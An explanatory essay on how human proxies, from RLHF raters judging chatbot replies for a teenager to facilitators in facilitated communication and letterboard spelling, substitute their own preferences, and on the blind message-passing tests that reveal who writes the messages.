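# How human proxies substitute their own preferences for those of the people they represent

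## Proxies, the people they speak for, and AI feedback

A proxy is a person who reports, predicts or decides on behalf of someone else. For example, a daughter might tell a surgeon what her unconscious father would want, or a parent might fill in a hospital questionnaire about a toddler's pain. The person a proxy claims to speak for is called the represented person, or the represented group if there are many. Proxies are useful because the represented person is often absent or cannot easily speak, and sometimes because asking them would cost too much.

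Substitution is the error in which a proxy reports their own preference as that of the person they represent. Some proxies do this knowingly. A sincere proxy can also do it without realizing, and then neither the proxy nor anyone who reads the report has an obvious reason to doubt it. Anyone who relies on a proxy therefore needs a way to tell whose preference a report reflects.

The clearest evidence that proxies substitute their own preferences comes from facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. The question of whether proxies do this has since come up in the training of AI chatbots, where companies pay people to judge replies meant for somebody else.

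### A choice between two replies

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that her project group ignored everything she said today and that she feels worthless. The developer has two candidate replies. Reply A warmly tells her that the chatbot hates what happened and will always be there to listen. Reply B is kind but cooler, reminds her that an AI has no feelings, and suggests how to raise the matter with the group. An adult rater picks B without the girl ever seeing either reply, and the developer's dataset records that B was preferred to A. Teenagers do bring such troubles to chatbots. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice.

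Suppose also that the girl would have chosen A. The rater has substituted her own preference for the girl's if she clicked B because she herself dislikes gushing software, and the line then counts as the girl's preference. But the same wrong line could have had other causes.

The rater may have had no view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people routinely answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that raters of AI output do the same. Random error reflects no preference of the rater's, so it is not substitution. Purely random errors also go both ways and tend to cancel out as raters are added, whereas a hundred raters who share a distaste for gushing will all choose B, and the developer will only grow more confident. But inconsistent raters' answers do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues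 removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Or the rater may have lied. She may have guessed that the girl would want A but entered B, perhaps because she thought her employer liked cautious replies. A proxy lies when she reports a preference she believes is wrong, whereas she substitutes when the preference she reports is her own. She does both if she knowingly enters her own taste under someone else's name, but a liar can also report a preference that nobody holds.

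Finally, a proxy may overrule someone openly. A rater who writes "she would rather have A, but B is better for her" has not misreported the person's preference, whether or not the rater has the right to overrule it. Clinicians routinely make such judgments. In the SAFE-Teen project, Mock and colleagues score chatbots against 22 safety criteria that they developed with clinicians. The criteria concern what is safe for a teenager, which may include replies that a teenager might not enjoy. A good score is misleading only if someone later takes it as teenagers' approval. Four clinicians in the same project did speak for teenagers in another task, when they judged whether a language model playing the teenager sounded like a real one.

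### Facilitated communication and its variants

Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed facilitated communication in 1977. At St Nicholas's Hospital in Melbourne, she had met Anne McDonald, a disabled young woman she later brought to live with her. Danish teachers had tried something similar in the 1960s, with little influence abroad. Douglas Biklen, a professor of education at Syracuse University, promoted Crossley's method in the United States from about 1990, mainly for autistic people who do not speak.

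In facilitated communication, a disabled person points to letters, pictures or objects on a board or keyboard while a helper, called a facilitator, usually supports their hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder (American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, *Facilitated Communication*, 2018 position statement). Proponents hold that many non-speaking people can already read and spell but cannot control their movements well enough to show it, and that touch and encouragement make up for this. In their view, the facilitator provides only support and is not a proxy, so readers can take the typed words as the disabled person's own. Blind tests contradicted this. Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues (2014) reviewed the experiments in *Facilitated communication and authorship* and concluded that facilitators write the messages.

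Later variants mostly do without the helper's supporting hand. Soma Mukhopadhyay created the Rapid Prompting Method for her autistic son (Zeliadt, 2019, *Analysis finds no evidence for popular autism communication method*). The helper holds up a letterboard and prompts the person to point, without pressing on the arm. Lessons begin with a choice between two written answers and work up to spelling out whole replies. Prompts can be spoken or physical, such as ripping paper or handing over a pencil. In its 2018 companion statement, *Rapid Prompting Method*, ASHA treats "letterboarding" and Spelling to Communicate as closely related techniques. ASHA also notes that the helper often moves the board, which gives the helper another way to influence where the finger lands.

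Facilitated communication had failed tests of who writes the messages, but ASHA found in 2018 that nobody had yet run such tests on rapid prompting. The professional bodies reject both methods. *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, which the board of the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted in May 2026, reports considerable evidence that facilitators write the messages in facilitated communication. For rapid prompting, it notes a lack of evidence and raises similar concerns. In June 2026, the National Autism Center (2026) warned families that discredited approaches had come back under new names.

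Some advocates disagree. *Right to Communicate for People with Limited or No Speech* (2023), a position paper of the Autism National Committee (AutCom), accepts all of these methods as valid. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) objected that the speech-language association had drawn up its statements without working with self-advocates, and called it dehumanizing to presume that users' words are not their own. The complaint about consultation is fair, since the association was ruling on other people's speech, but it doesn't show who chooses the letters.

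### From a rater's click to a chatbot's behaviour

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to shape chatbots with human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version, for which OpenAI employed about 40 contractors.

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them.
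2. The model produces several answers to a prompt (between four and nine), and a contractor ranks them from best to worst.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those rankings. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number.
4. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

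Step 3 is where the rater's click does its work. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two replies to the 14-year-old. The reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers B is

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If B scores one point higher than A, the predicted probability is about 73%; at two points it is about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which means making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. When a rater picks B, training therefore tends to raise B's score relative to A's, and because the reward model generalises, the choice can also affect scores for similar replies to similar prompts. The formula includes the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but nothing that represents the girl.

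Step 4 needs no new human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 unlabeled prompts, with the reward model standing in for the contractors, who had stood in for the users. Other methods change parts of this process. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in "constitutional" methods a language model makes the comparisons, guided by principles that people have written. The question of whose judgment the comparisons express still arises with these methods, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

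OpenAI asked its contractors to do their best to infer what the user who wrote each prompt had intended. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors were not those users and could misjudge what a user meant. Contractors also could not see the setting in which a prompt or reply would appear. None of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves was under 18, so any of them faced with the 14-year-old's message would have been an adult guessing what its sender meant.

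### What the rater was asked to do

A developer could ask the rater at least three questions: which reply the rater prefers, which better fits the developer's policy on distressed minors, and which a 14-year-old in this state would prefer. The rater could click on B in answer to any of them.

The first question calls for direct annotation, in which raters report their own judgment of an item. The last calls for perspective-taking annotation, in which raters estimate how another person or group would judge it. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for online comments. A direct rater answers "Do you find this comment toxic?" A perspective-taker estimates what percentage of a group, such as women, would find it toxic, and the right answer is the average of women's own ratings of the comment. The estimates can therefore be checked, and raters often misjudge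 groups other than their own.

Amin and colleagues give the example of an older rater who has to estimate how Gen Z would judge the slang word "slay". The rater may go wrong by thinking only of the few young people they know, which is a failure of knowledge. Or the rater may recall a young speaker accurately but still interpret the word by their own norms, as violent when the speaker meant praise, which is substitution.

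Only a perspective-taker is told to act as a proxy. A rater who answers for herself is the best authority on her own taste, but she becomes a proxy, perhaps without ever knowing it, when a developer treats her answer as what users want. Her preferences then replace theirs even though she has made no mistake, so better raters would not fix the problem. Anthropic's early work used something close to this arrangement, according to an account quoted by Coyne, in which crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

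A rater who applies a rubric primarily represents whoever wrote it. Coyne calls this role "extension" because the rater extends the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide. Coyne's example of a typical question is "Which best fits company policy?", where the rater represents the developer. Here too, the rater becomes a proxy for users only when the developer treats the result as the users' preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning their model partly to their own preferences as researchers.

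Coyne describes two roles for raters besides extension. Raters may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, for example by judging whether most people would find a reply offensive. Or they may hold authority, as members of a representative panel that decides how the system should behave. Whether a rater's use of her own preference counts as substitution depends on her role. It is a fault when she is asked about "most people", but a panel member with authority is supposed to answer with her own preference.

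Actual instructions can mix these roles. In its guide for final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors that an answer should follow the user's intention, but in borderline cases it told them to consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Raters who followed both instructions would go by the girl's wishes when the two replies were far apart and by their own when the replies were close. Coyne argues that such instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply, and that the resulting data mix answers to different questions. However, all 19 contractors who responded to a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. This is weak evidence against Coyne, since each of them could have settled on a different reading and still found the instructions clear.

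### First-party and third-party labels

A first-party label is a judgment by the person whose preference or state is in question, and a third-party label is someone else's judgment about it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labeled the emotions in their own posts, and strangers then labeled the same posts. The two sets of labels agreed only poorly to fairly. Whether a label is first-party depends on the claim it is used to support. When the adult rater clicks "I prefer B", the click is a first-party label of her own preference, but it becomes a third-party label if it is recorded as the girl's preference.

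A real experiment closely resembles the running example. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports a study in which 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 saw two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised to be there for the student. In the other, it kept a neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Excluding people who wanted neither or were unsure, 66.8% of the adolescents chose the warm style and 13.8% chose the neutral one, compared with 53.4% and 28.8% of the parents. The rest liked both equally.

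The paper describes the parents' task in two ways, so it is unclear whether the gap measures how badly parents speak for their children. According to the description of the procedure, everyone chose a chatbot to use in their own lives, which would make the parents direct raters and the gap an ordinary difference in taste. But the introduction says parents chose the style they preferred for their adolescent, in which case they might have been predicting the child's choice or picking what they thought was good for the child. Kim and colleagues had expected parents to lean towards the neutral style out of concern about emotional over-reliance, which fits best with parents picking what they thought was good for the child. Agreement would not have shown that parents were speaking for their children either, because more than half the parents chose the warm style, so a parent who considered only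 their own taste would often have matched their child.

The same study attributes parents' answers to their children. Its results section describes adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot as having "reported lower family relationship quality", but according to the methods section, the parents filled in that questionnaire.

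## Blind tests of who writes the messages

When a parent and a child both like the warm chatbot, the parent's choice doesn't show whose taste it reflects. Researchers who study facilitated communication face the same difficulty. If the facilitator and the disabled person both know that a picture shows a cup, either of them could be spelling "cup". Researchers therefore use message-passing tests, in which they control what each partner knows and check whose knowledge appears in the typing.

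### How a message-passing test works

1. A tester recruits a disabled person and a facilitator who already type together, and chooses pictures of everyday things.
2. The tester puts a screen between them, or asks the facilitator to close their eyes, so that each partner sees only what the tester wants them to see.
3. The tester shows the pictures. In the open condition, both partners see the same one. In the blind condition, only the disabled person sees one. In the mismatched condition, each sees a different one, and the tester doesn't tell them so.
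4. The facilitator, who can see the keyboard again, supports the disabled person's hand as usual while the pair types what the disabled person saw.
5. A scorer compares the typed words with the pictures, ideally without knowing which condition produced them.

Suppose the disabled person always sees a cup, and the facilitator sees a bus in the mismatched condition. The expected message depends on who chooses the letters.

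| Who chooses the letters | Open | Blind | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disabled person | "cup" | "cup" | "cup" |
| The facilitator | "cup" | a guess or nonsense | "bus" |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | "cup" | sometimes "cup" | sometimes "cup", sometimes "bus" |
| The disabled person, but anxiety or trouble finding words gets in the way | often wrong | often wrong | often wrong, but not "bus" |
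| The disabled person, who has had no practice in telling people things they don't know | "cup" | often wrong | often wrong, but not "bus" |

Open trials can't show whether the disabled person or the facilitator is writing, because either would be expected to type "cup". They are still a useful check on the task, because a pair that types "cup" has shown that at least one member can recognise the picture and spell the word under test conditions.

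In a blind trial, a long run of correct answers that the facilitator could not have known or guessed would be strong evidence that the disabled person wrote them, so the test gives the method a fair chance. A failure is easier to dispute, because the facilitator may have been writing without the information or the disabled person may have frozen.

Mismatched trials are the most informative because they can show where a wrong answer came from. If the disabled person sees a cup, the facilitator sees a bus, and the pair types "bus", the word almost certainly came from the facilitator. Anxiety might keep somebody from typing "cup", but it wouldn't explain how they could name a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, call hiding each partner's material from the other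 the "gold standard".

Testers use pictures and words because they can check the answers. They can't check a message such as "I want to live somewhere else" in the same way, so anyone who relies on it has to infer who wrote it from the test results. If the same person and facilitator fail the tests with the same kind of support, it is reasonable to infer that the facilitator wrote the message. Passing is weaker evidence that the person wrote it, since someone who can type "cup" might still have a facilitator who finishes their sentences.

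### The early American tests

Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, ran one of the first American tests of facilitated communication, and they expected it to vindicate the method. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues published the results in 1993 as *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*. The nine facilitators firmly believed in the method, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an account on a website that opposes it. They told the participants that the test was mainly meant to show other people that facilitated communication was real. The 12 participants were the most competent typists in the centre's autism programme, and nine of them reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations with a facilitator's support.

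The participants named pictures of familiar objects in three arrangements: with a facilitator who had not seen the picture, with no physical support, and with a facilitator who saw either the same picture or a different one. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitators' pictures, according to the abstract reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. According to the website's account, 180 trials produced no clearly correct name for the participant's picture. That total presumably excludes trials in which both partners saw the same picture, since pairs named some of those correctly. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were unknowingly determining what the pairs typed.

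Also in 1993, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues tested 21 autistic people three times: without facilitation, with it, and again with it after 20 hours of training in the method. A screening procedure kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions in both facilitated tests. No participant showed unexpected literacy in either one, even after the training, though some facilitators had reported seeing new abilities during the training sessions. According to *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same critical website, two of the researchers had attended workshops given by Douglas Biklen, the method's main American promoter, or by his assistant.

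Eberlin and colleagues' abstract mentions no mismatched trials, so its main result is a failure to pass messages. That result is more open to dispute than Wheeler and colleagues' finding. A separate analysis found that some of the facilitators influenced the typing, but did not find this for all of them.

### Eleven pupils in Finland

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to avoid the complaints that researchers in earlier tests had picked the wrong cases and used an unnatural setting. They recruited every pupil who used facilitated communication in the only two schools reported to use it regularly in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The 11 pupils were between 7 and 15 years old and had used it for one to three years. School staff judged from the typing that six of them were intellectually normal or even superior.

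The schools chose the classroom assistants they considered the most successful facilitators. A speech therapist who already worked with the pupils ran the sessions, mostly in her usual therapy room, and stopped when a pupil or facilitator showed discomfort. She held papers out of the facilitator's sight, or asked the facilitator to close their eyes until it was time to type, rather than using screens. The scoring was generous and accepted "bll" for "ball".

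Saloviita and colleagues obtained these numbers of correct answers:

| Task | Facilitator knew the answer | Facilitator did not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 63 of 72 | 1 of 41 |
| Naming pictures | not tried | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | not tried | 0 of 35 |
| Reading words | 18 of 28 | 2 of 72 |
| Total | 81 of 100 | 3 of 182 |

In the blind trials, no pair correctly named the toy car, the doll, the ball or the watch. When the therapist showed the same four objects with the facilitators watching, the pairs got 30 of 36 right, so the difficulty of the objects does not explain the gap.

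In the picture-naming task, the facilitators saw different pictures from the pupils. Of the 24 intelligible answers, 13 contained something that appeared only in the facilitator's pictures. One pair typed that a person was standing at a bus stop. The pupil's pictures showed a car, a train, a cup and a glass, but one of the facilitator's showed a man in front of a bus. In the reading task, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 trials in which the partners had different words.

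For the descriptions, the therapist gave each facilitator a true but vague hint, such as "sleeps" for a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage. None of the answers mentioned a rabbit or a cage, but four contained the word "sleeps". One seven-year-old boy's answer was "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". He typed fast, he never resisted the facilitator's hand, and a psychologist had credited him with superior intelligence and a photographic memory. All four of his descriptions were faultless sentences that followed the hints. When he was shown a picture of a turtle under a leaf, the typed sentence was about a man reading the newspaper. The Finnish word *lehti* means both "leaf" and "newspaper", so the facilitator had apparently taken the hint to mean a newspaper.

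The three correct answers are weak evidence for the method. One was "pocketknife", an object that facilitators had seen in an earlier task, and the same pair had typed that word just before, when the pupil was looking at a ball. The other two were only partly right and mixed common words ("boy" and "watch") with wrong ones.

The therapist also asked eight pupils to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. This time both partners knew the answer, but all eight pupils typed nonsense. One boy could write his five-letter name correctly with a pen, but what he typed contained none of its letters. When the therapist quietly turned the keyboard face down, two pupils turned it back over, and the rest kept tapping on the blank side.

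The study has gaps. Facilitators could have peeked when their eyes were meant to be closed, although the therapist noticed nobody doing so, and peeking would only have produced more correct answers. Three of the 11 pupils completed only part of the tests. One of them, a girl, refused facilitation and answered aloud, so she produced no facilitated typing to judge. Saloviita and colleagues correctly count her as a case in which the method was not validated, but this is different from a failed test.

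### What people could do without a facilitator

Two of the Finnish pupils could read and write short words by themselves, and both did worse with a facilitator. One was a ten-year-old girl with autism who could type with all ten fingers. Shown a teddy bear eating honey, she wrote "nallesyö hunajaa", which is "teddy eats honey" with a space missing. With a facilitator, the result was "ollo illoillo oppi", which means nothing.

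The therapist asked ten of the pupils to point to things without a facilitator. Eight pointed correctly to all ten pictures, so they evidently did not need anyone to steady their hands. Only the two who could write could find letters and numbers. The others failed on every letter, although most pupils had been typing full sentences with a facilitator at school.

A failed message-passing test shows who wrote the message, but it doesn't show that the disabled person has nothing to say. Four of the Finnish pupils sometimes resisted the facilitator's support by force, or by spitting and kicking, which may have expressed their wishes more clearly than anything typed on the keyboard.

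Simon, Toll and Whitehair tested seven pupils in 1994, and for two of them some facilitated messages seemed to contain information that the facilitator lacked. They retested one of the pupils for a 1996 paper and found no valid facilitated message in any trial. According to *Controlled Studies*, the same pupil scored 100% with the Picture Exchange Communication System, in which people communicate by handing over picture cards, and preferred it. The pupil understood the questions, knew the answers, and could give them when the method did not depend on someone else's hand.

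### What the reviews add

In *Facilitated communication since 1995*, Mostert (2001) examined research published after two large reviews in 1995. He agreed with those reviews that proponents had largely failed to substantiate their claims, and he discounted two papers that reported success under controlled conditions. Saloviita and colleagues point out that the supportive results in his review came from studies in which facilitators had access to the requested information.

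*Facilitated communication and authorship* is a 2014 review by Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication. They sorted the literature into experiments, numerical descriptions of typed text, qualitative studies and anecdotes, and used only the experiments to decide who writes the messages. They call the evidence against the method "unequivocal". Hemsley and colleagues repeated the search for later papers to inform the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's 2018 statement. None of the 18 papers that qualified contained a new test of authorship. Three were qualitative studies and 15 were commentaries, of which 14 criticised the method.

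These reviews aren't independent confirmations, because they draw largely on the same experiments and Schlosser worked on both the 2014 and the 2018 review. Their conclusion is persuasive because the experiments agree so well, even though different teams ran them with different equipment. Some used screens, some played different questions through two sets of headphones, and some sent the facilitator out of the room. Hirshoren and Gregory (1995) tested 22 people and found that at most 2 of 192 responses could have come from the disabled person. Even *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021), which argues for the method, accepts that most controlled studies failed to confirm it.

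Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, contrast about 40 unfavourable quantitative studies, most of them from the 1990s, with more than 100 peer-reviewed articles that they regard as validating the method. Many of these articles analyse the style of the typed text, video of the typing, or interviews. Heyworth and colleagues object that reviewers dismiss all of this evidence because they rank experiments above every other kind of knowledge.

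However, the reviewers had good reason to leave such studies out. Odd spellings and unusual phrases may be the disabled person's own style, or they may result from the facilitator steering that person's finger. Researchers who conduct an interview through a facilitator assume that the disabled person is answering. Even a hundred studies whose results would be much the same whoever was typing cannot outweigh a few whose results depend on who was typing.

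### When some messages got through

Proponents have also run controlled studies. The best known is *Investigation of authorship in facilitated communication* (1996) by Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham, with more than 30 users. The researchers presented a word to the user while the facilitator was out of the room, and the facilitator then came in to support the typing. Some users typed the words correctly, and their scores improved with practice.

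According to *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a series of critical articles, facilitators had open access to the test words. A facilitator who knows that the answer is one of five words will guess correctly about one time in five without receiving any message. The Finnish pocketknife example suggests that facilitators do guess in this way, probably without meaning to. Improvement with practice does not show that the users were learning to pass messages, since their facilitators were getting the same practice.

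Two smaller studies from 1996 have similar weaknesses. Weiss, Wagner and Bauman described a boy who answered specific questions about stories he had heard without his facilitator present. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, another page from the critical website, reports that an intermediate phase exposed the supposedly uninformed facilitator to material from the test, and that referees checked the facilitator's ignorance only in the third trial. In Sheehan and Matuozzi's study, three users sometimes typed information that their facilitators did not have. But the facilitators could keep asking questions after an inconsistent answer, and some of the information was about the users' likes and dislikes, which nobody could verify.

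Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, reports results that are harder to dismiss. She had nine users play a computer game in which they matched a word to one of four definitions, and she turned the screen so the facilitator could not see it. The users played voluntarily and could practise. Someone who guesses should score 25%. Four of the nine did significantly better in at least one blind game, with scores between 41% and 70%. One woman got 9 of 13 items right, which a guesser would do about once in a thousand games.

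So luck is a poor explanation. Cues from the experimenter are a better one, since Olney could see both the screen and the pair. She thought accidental cueing unlikely but did not rule it out. She also let users stop whenever they liked, so some scores may have been high because the user stopped after a run of correct answers. When the four successful users tried ten items each without a facilitator, together they got 9 of 40 right, about what guessing would produce, although one man got 5 of his 10. Olney concluded that she had only limited evidence of literacy.

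Supporters could read the drop in scores as proof that the physical support helps, while critics could read it as a sign that somebody else was supplying the answers. A mismatched condition would have helped to separate these readings, but Olney's study had none. Her results justify another test of the same kind with the experimenter out of sight, but not trusting facilitated messages from people who haven't passed such a test.

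### Anxiety, missing words and lack of practice

The test results don't fit Biklen's suggestion that many users fail because they have trouble finding an exact word on demand. In the mismatched trials, Wheeler and colleagues' pairs typed many words that correctly named the facilitators' pictures. In Finland, the description task accepted any approximate account of the picture, which should have helped people who could not find a particular word, but the pairs still got nothing right. Vazquez (1995) tested the word-finding idea over five months with three autistic people, using objects to handle and presenting the evaluation as a game. According to *Controlled Studies*, she found no independent typing. One person who was looking at a banana typed "little green garbage truck".

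Others blame anxiety. Heyworth and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar room, sensory overload and the stress of performing can all disrupt communication for autistic people who do not speak, and that studies which reduce these pressures are more likely to support the method. The concern is reasonable, and some researchers allowed for it. Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) tested seven people with familiar facilitators in natural surroundings, ended a session if the person seemed anxious, and still found that the facilitators controlled the typing. The Finnish researchers took similar precautions.

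Anxiety also explains the results poorly. Pupils would have to be anxious when the facilitator didn't know the answer but not when the facilitator did, even with the same people in the same room naming the same ball. The Finnish therapist saw no difference in how pupils behaved on the two kinds of item, and the facilitators reported none, which counts against the possibility that facilitators who didn't know the answer grew tense and upset the pupils.

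Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues Wayne and Golino suggest in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020) that some non-speaking children may fail message-passing tests because of how they learned to communicate. Speaking children spend years learning to report things that their listener doesn't know, with adults prompting and correcting them. Non-speaking children miss this training, and when they later learn to type or point with an assistant, the lessons concern material that the assistant already knows.

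Unlike anxiety, lack of practice could explain why a pair succeeds in open trials and fails in blind ones, but not why a pupil would type the name of the picture shown to the facilitator. It also doesn't explain the results of the Finnish name test, in which the pupils had nothing unfamiliar to report and only had to point to the letters of their names. Researchers could easily test Jaswal's suggestion by letting users practice passing messages as much as they wanted before the real trials, while keeping the answers from the facilitators throughout.

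Heyworth and colleagues also accuse researchers of "myside bias", meaning that they design and interpret studies in line with their own beliefs. Such bias is common, but it can't explain the result at O.D. Heck, where the staff believed in the method and wanted to prove it. A mismatched trial also leaves little to interpretation, because independent scorers can check whether the typed word is "cup" or "bus" without holding any view about autism.

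Their most serious moral charge is that researchers commit "epistemological violence", treating a demeaning interpretation of a group as established knowledge, when they presume that non-speaking people are incompetent. They point to former users who now type without physical support. If someone can type with no helper in a position to cue them, the typing is theirs, and nobody should dismiss it because of how they learned. But this doesn't show that their earlier, facilitated messages were also their own. The ten-year-old Finnish girl could write by herself, yet the messages she typed with a facilitator didn't express what she had to say.

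Testing users need not mean presuming they are incompetent, since the test examines the facilitator's contribution at least as much as the user's ability. A typed message could lead to a change of home or medication, and Wheeler and colleagues made their own moral argument, warning that treating a facilitator's words as a client's preferences would undermine any plan meant to centre on the client.

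### The eye-tracking dispute

Jaswal and colleagues chose to record where people looked while they spelled rather than run a message-passing test. The nine participants were non-speaking autistic people, on average 20 years old, whom a training centre considered skilled letterboard users. An assistant held the board upright without touching the participant. She read a text aloud and asked 24 questions about it, some with a single right answer and some open-ended, while glasses tracked the participant's gaze.

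About 94% of the letters the participants pointed to were correct for the word they were spelling, and the typical gap between letters within a word was just under a second. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, usually about half a second before. The share ranged from 32% for one participant to 99% for another, but all nine looked first more often than a simulation of random looking would predict.

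The timing resembled fluent typing by non-autistic adults in two ways. Participants slowed down at the start of a new word. They were also faster with common English letter pairs, such as "nt", than with rare ones, such as "tn", even after the researchers allowed for the distance between the letters.

Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues from the assistant could hardly produce this. For a participant to spell "sunflower", the assistant would have to signal each letter in turn, out of 26 possibilities, and the participant would have to notice each signal, decode it and act on it. The researchers would expect spelling done this way to be slow and full of mistakes.

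The data count against one account of letterboard spelling, in which a passive person holds out a finger and the assistant moves the board under it. In the Finnish classrooms, by contrast, pupils rarely looked steadily at the keyboard. But the study did not measure how fast a practised pair can pass cues, so the claim that cueing would be too slow remains a judgment. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles* points out that the assistant knew the questions and held the board, and that small movements of the board could have guided both the eyes and the finger. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that she sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished spelling it, which they compare to the way speaking people complete each other's sentences.

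The spelling rhythms are also weaker evidence of authorship than they look. Pausing before a new word and spelling common letter pairs quickly suggest that a fluent speller planned the text, but the assistant was a fluent speller too. If she was cueing the letters, the rhythms could be hers. Fluency had misled people before, as with the seven-year-old in Finland, though his facilitator was holding his hand.

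Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, a newsletter, accuses the critics of contradicting themselves by saying both that facilitators cue users to the right letters and that users don't point to the letters facilitators read out. The two could happen in different sessions, so the claims don't strictly contradict each other, but critics should say which one they think explains a given case. Of the two, only cueing could apply to the eye-tracking study, because trained coders identified the letters each participant touched from the video, without relying on the assistant. The researchers dropped a tenth participant whose pointing the coders could not make out.

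Much of the dispute would end if someone repeated the study with the same glasses, board and participants, but asked questions the assistant had not heard. If the participants still answered correctly at one letter a second, cueing would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Letterboard methods in 2026

Facilitated communication has failed the test many times, but the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate still lack an adequate published test. In 2017, Schlosser and colleagues found 108 studies that mentioned rapid prompting, none of which had used message passing to establish authorship. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, a new review by his group, due to appear in the *Review Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders*, covers 5,856 studies that mention rapid prompting or its variants. None met the reviewers' standard for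 a test of authorship.

Jaswal considers that standard too narrow because it excludes eye-tracking and analyses of movement and style. John Damaio, an occupational therapist at Pace University who is preparing his own review, thinks Jaswal's work already proves authorship. Schlosser thinks advocates carry the burden of proof. He is right, because a letterboard helper who knows the answer and holds the board has much the same opportunities for influence as a facilitator. But letterboarding has not yet been blind-tested. The results for facilitated communication give reason to suspect that letterboard helpers write the messages, but they do not show that every helper does.

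In 2018, the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* was about to publish a message-passing study of a minimally verbal man or boy and his mother, who served as his facilitator. She withdrew her consent because she believed that readers could identify her, and the paper never appeared in the journal. Its abstract, still available on a preprint server, reports no evidence of authentic communication in blinded and unblinded trials with this one pair.

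The methods are spreading. Critics count more than 100 clinics and schools that teach them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed two letterboard users to the 20-member federal autism panel in January 2026. At the panel's first public session in April, three other members said their non-speaking adult children were learning to spell, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The panel also passed a resolution calling "robust" communication programmes essential for autistic people.

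Advocates consider message-passing tests unethical and likely to cause anxiety. In a January 2026 commentary, Jaswal and co-authors wrote that they did not have more such studies in mind. David Amaral, a psychiatry researcher at the University of California, Davis, and the editor who invited the commentary, disagrees. He believes that some autistic people may benefit from these methods, especially those who go on to spell independently. He calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" for identifying them, as long as researchers test enough people to see for whom it works.

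## How a facilitator writes without knowing it

Lying is a poor explanation for the blind test results, since facilitators such as those at O.D. Heck had wanted to show that the method worked. Hundreds of facilitators have reported a strong impression that their partner was the source of the typing. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow think it unlikely that so many people would lie, and they ask how someone can type a long, intelligent message and believe that another person wrote it.

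### From an expectation to a message

Suppose a facilitator is supporting the hand of a man who keeps glancing at the kitchen door just before noon.

1. She expects him to say that he wants lunch.
2. With "lunch" in mind, she relaxes her pressure slightly as his finger passes over the L, without meaning to.
3. His finger drops onto the L, and then onto the U in the same way.
4. She sees "LU" on the screen and recognises the start of a word. She now expects an N, so her next unintended signal is more precise.
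5. The finished word fits the situation, and she felt herself doing nothing except steadying a hand, so she credits him with it. She is now surer that he can spell, and she brings that confidence to the next message.

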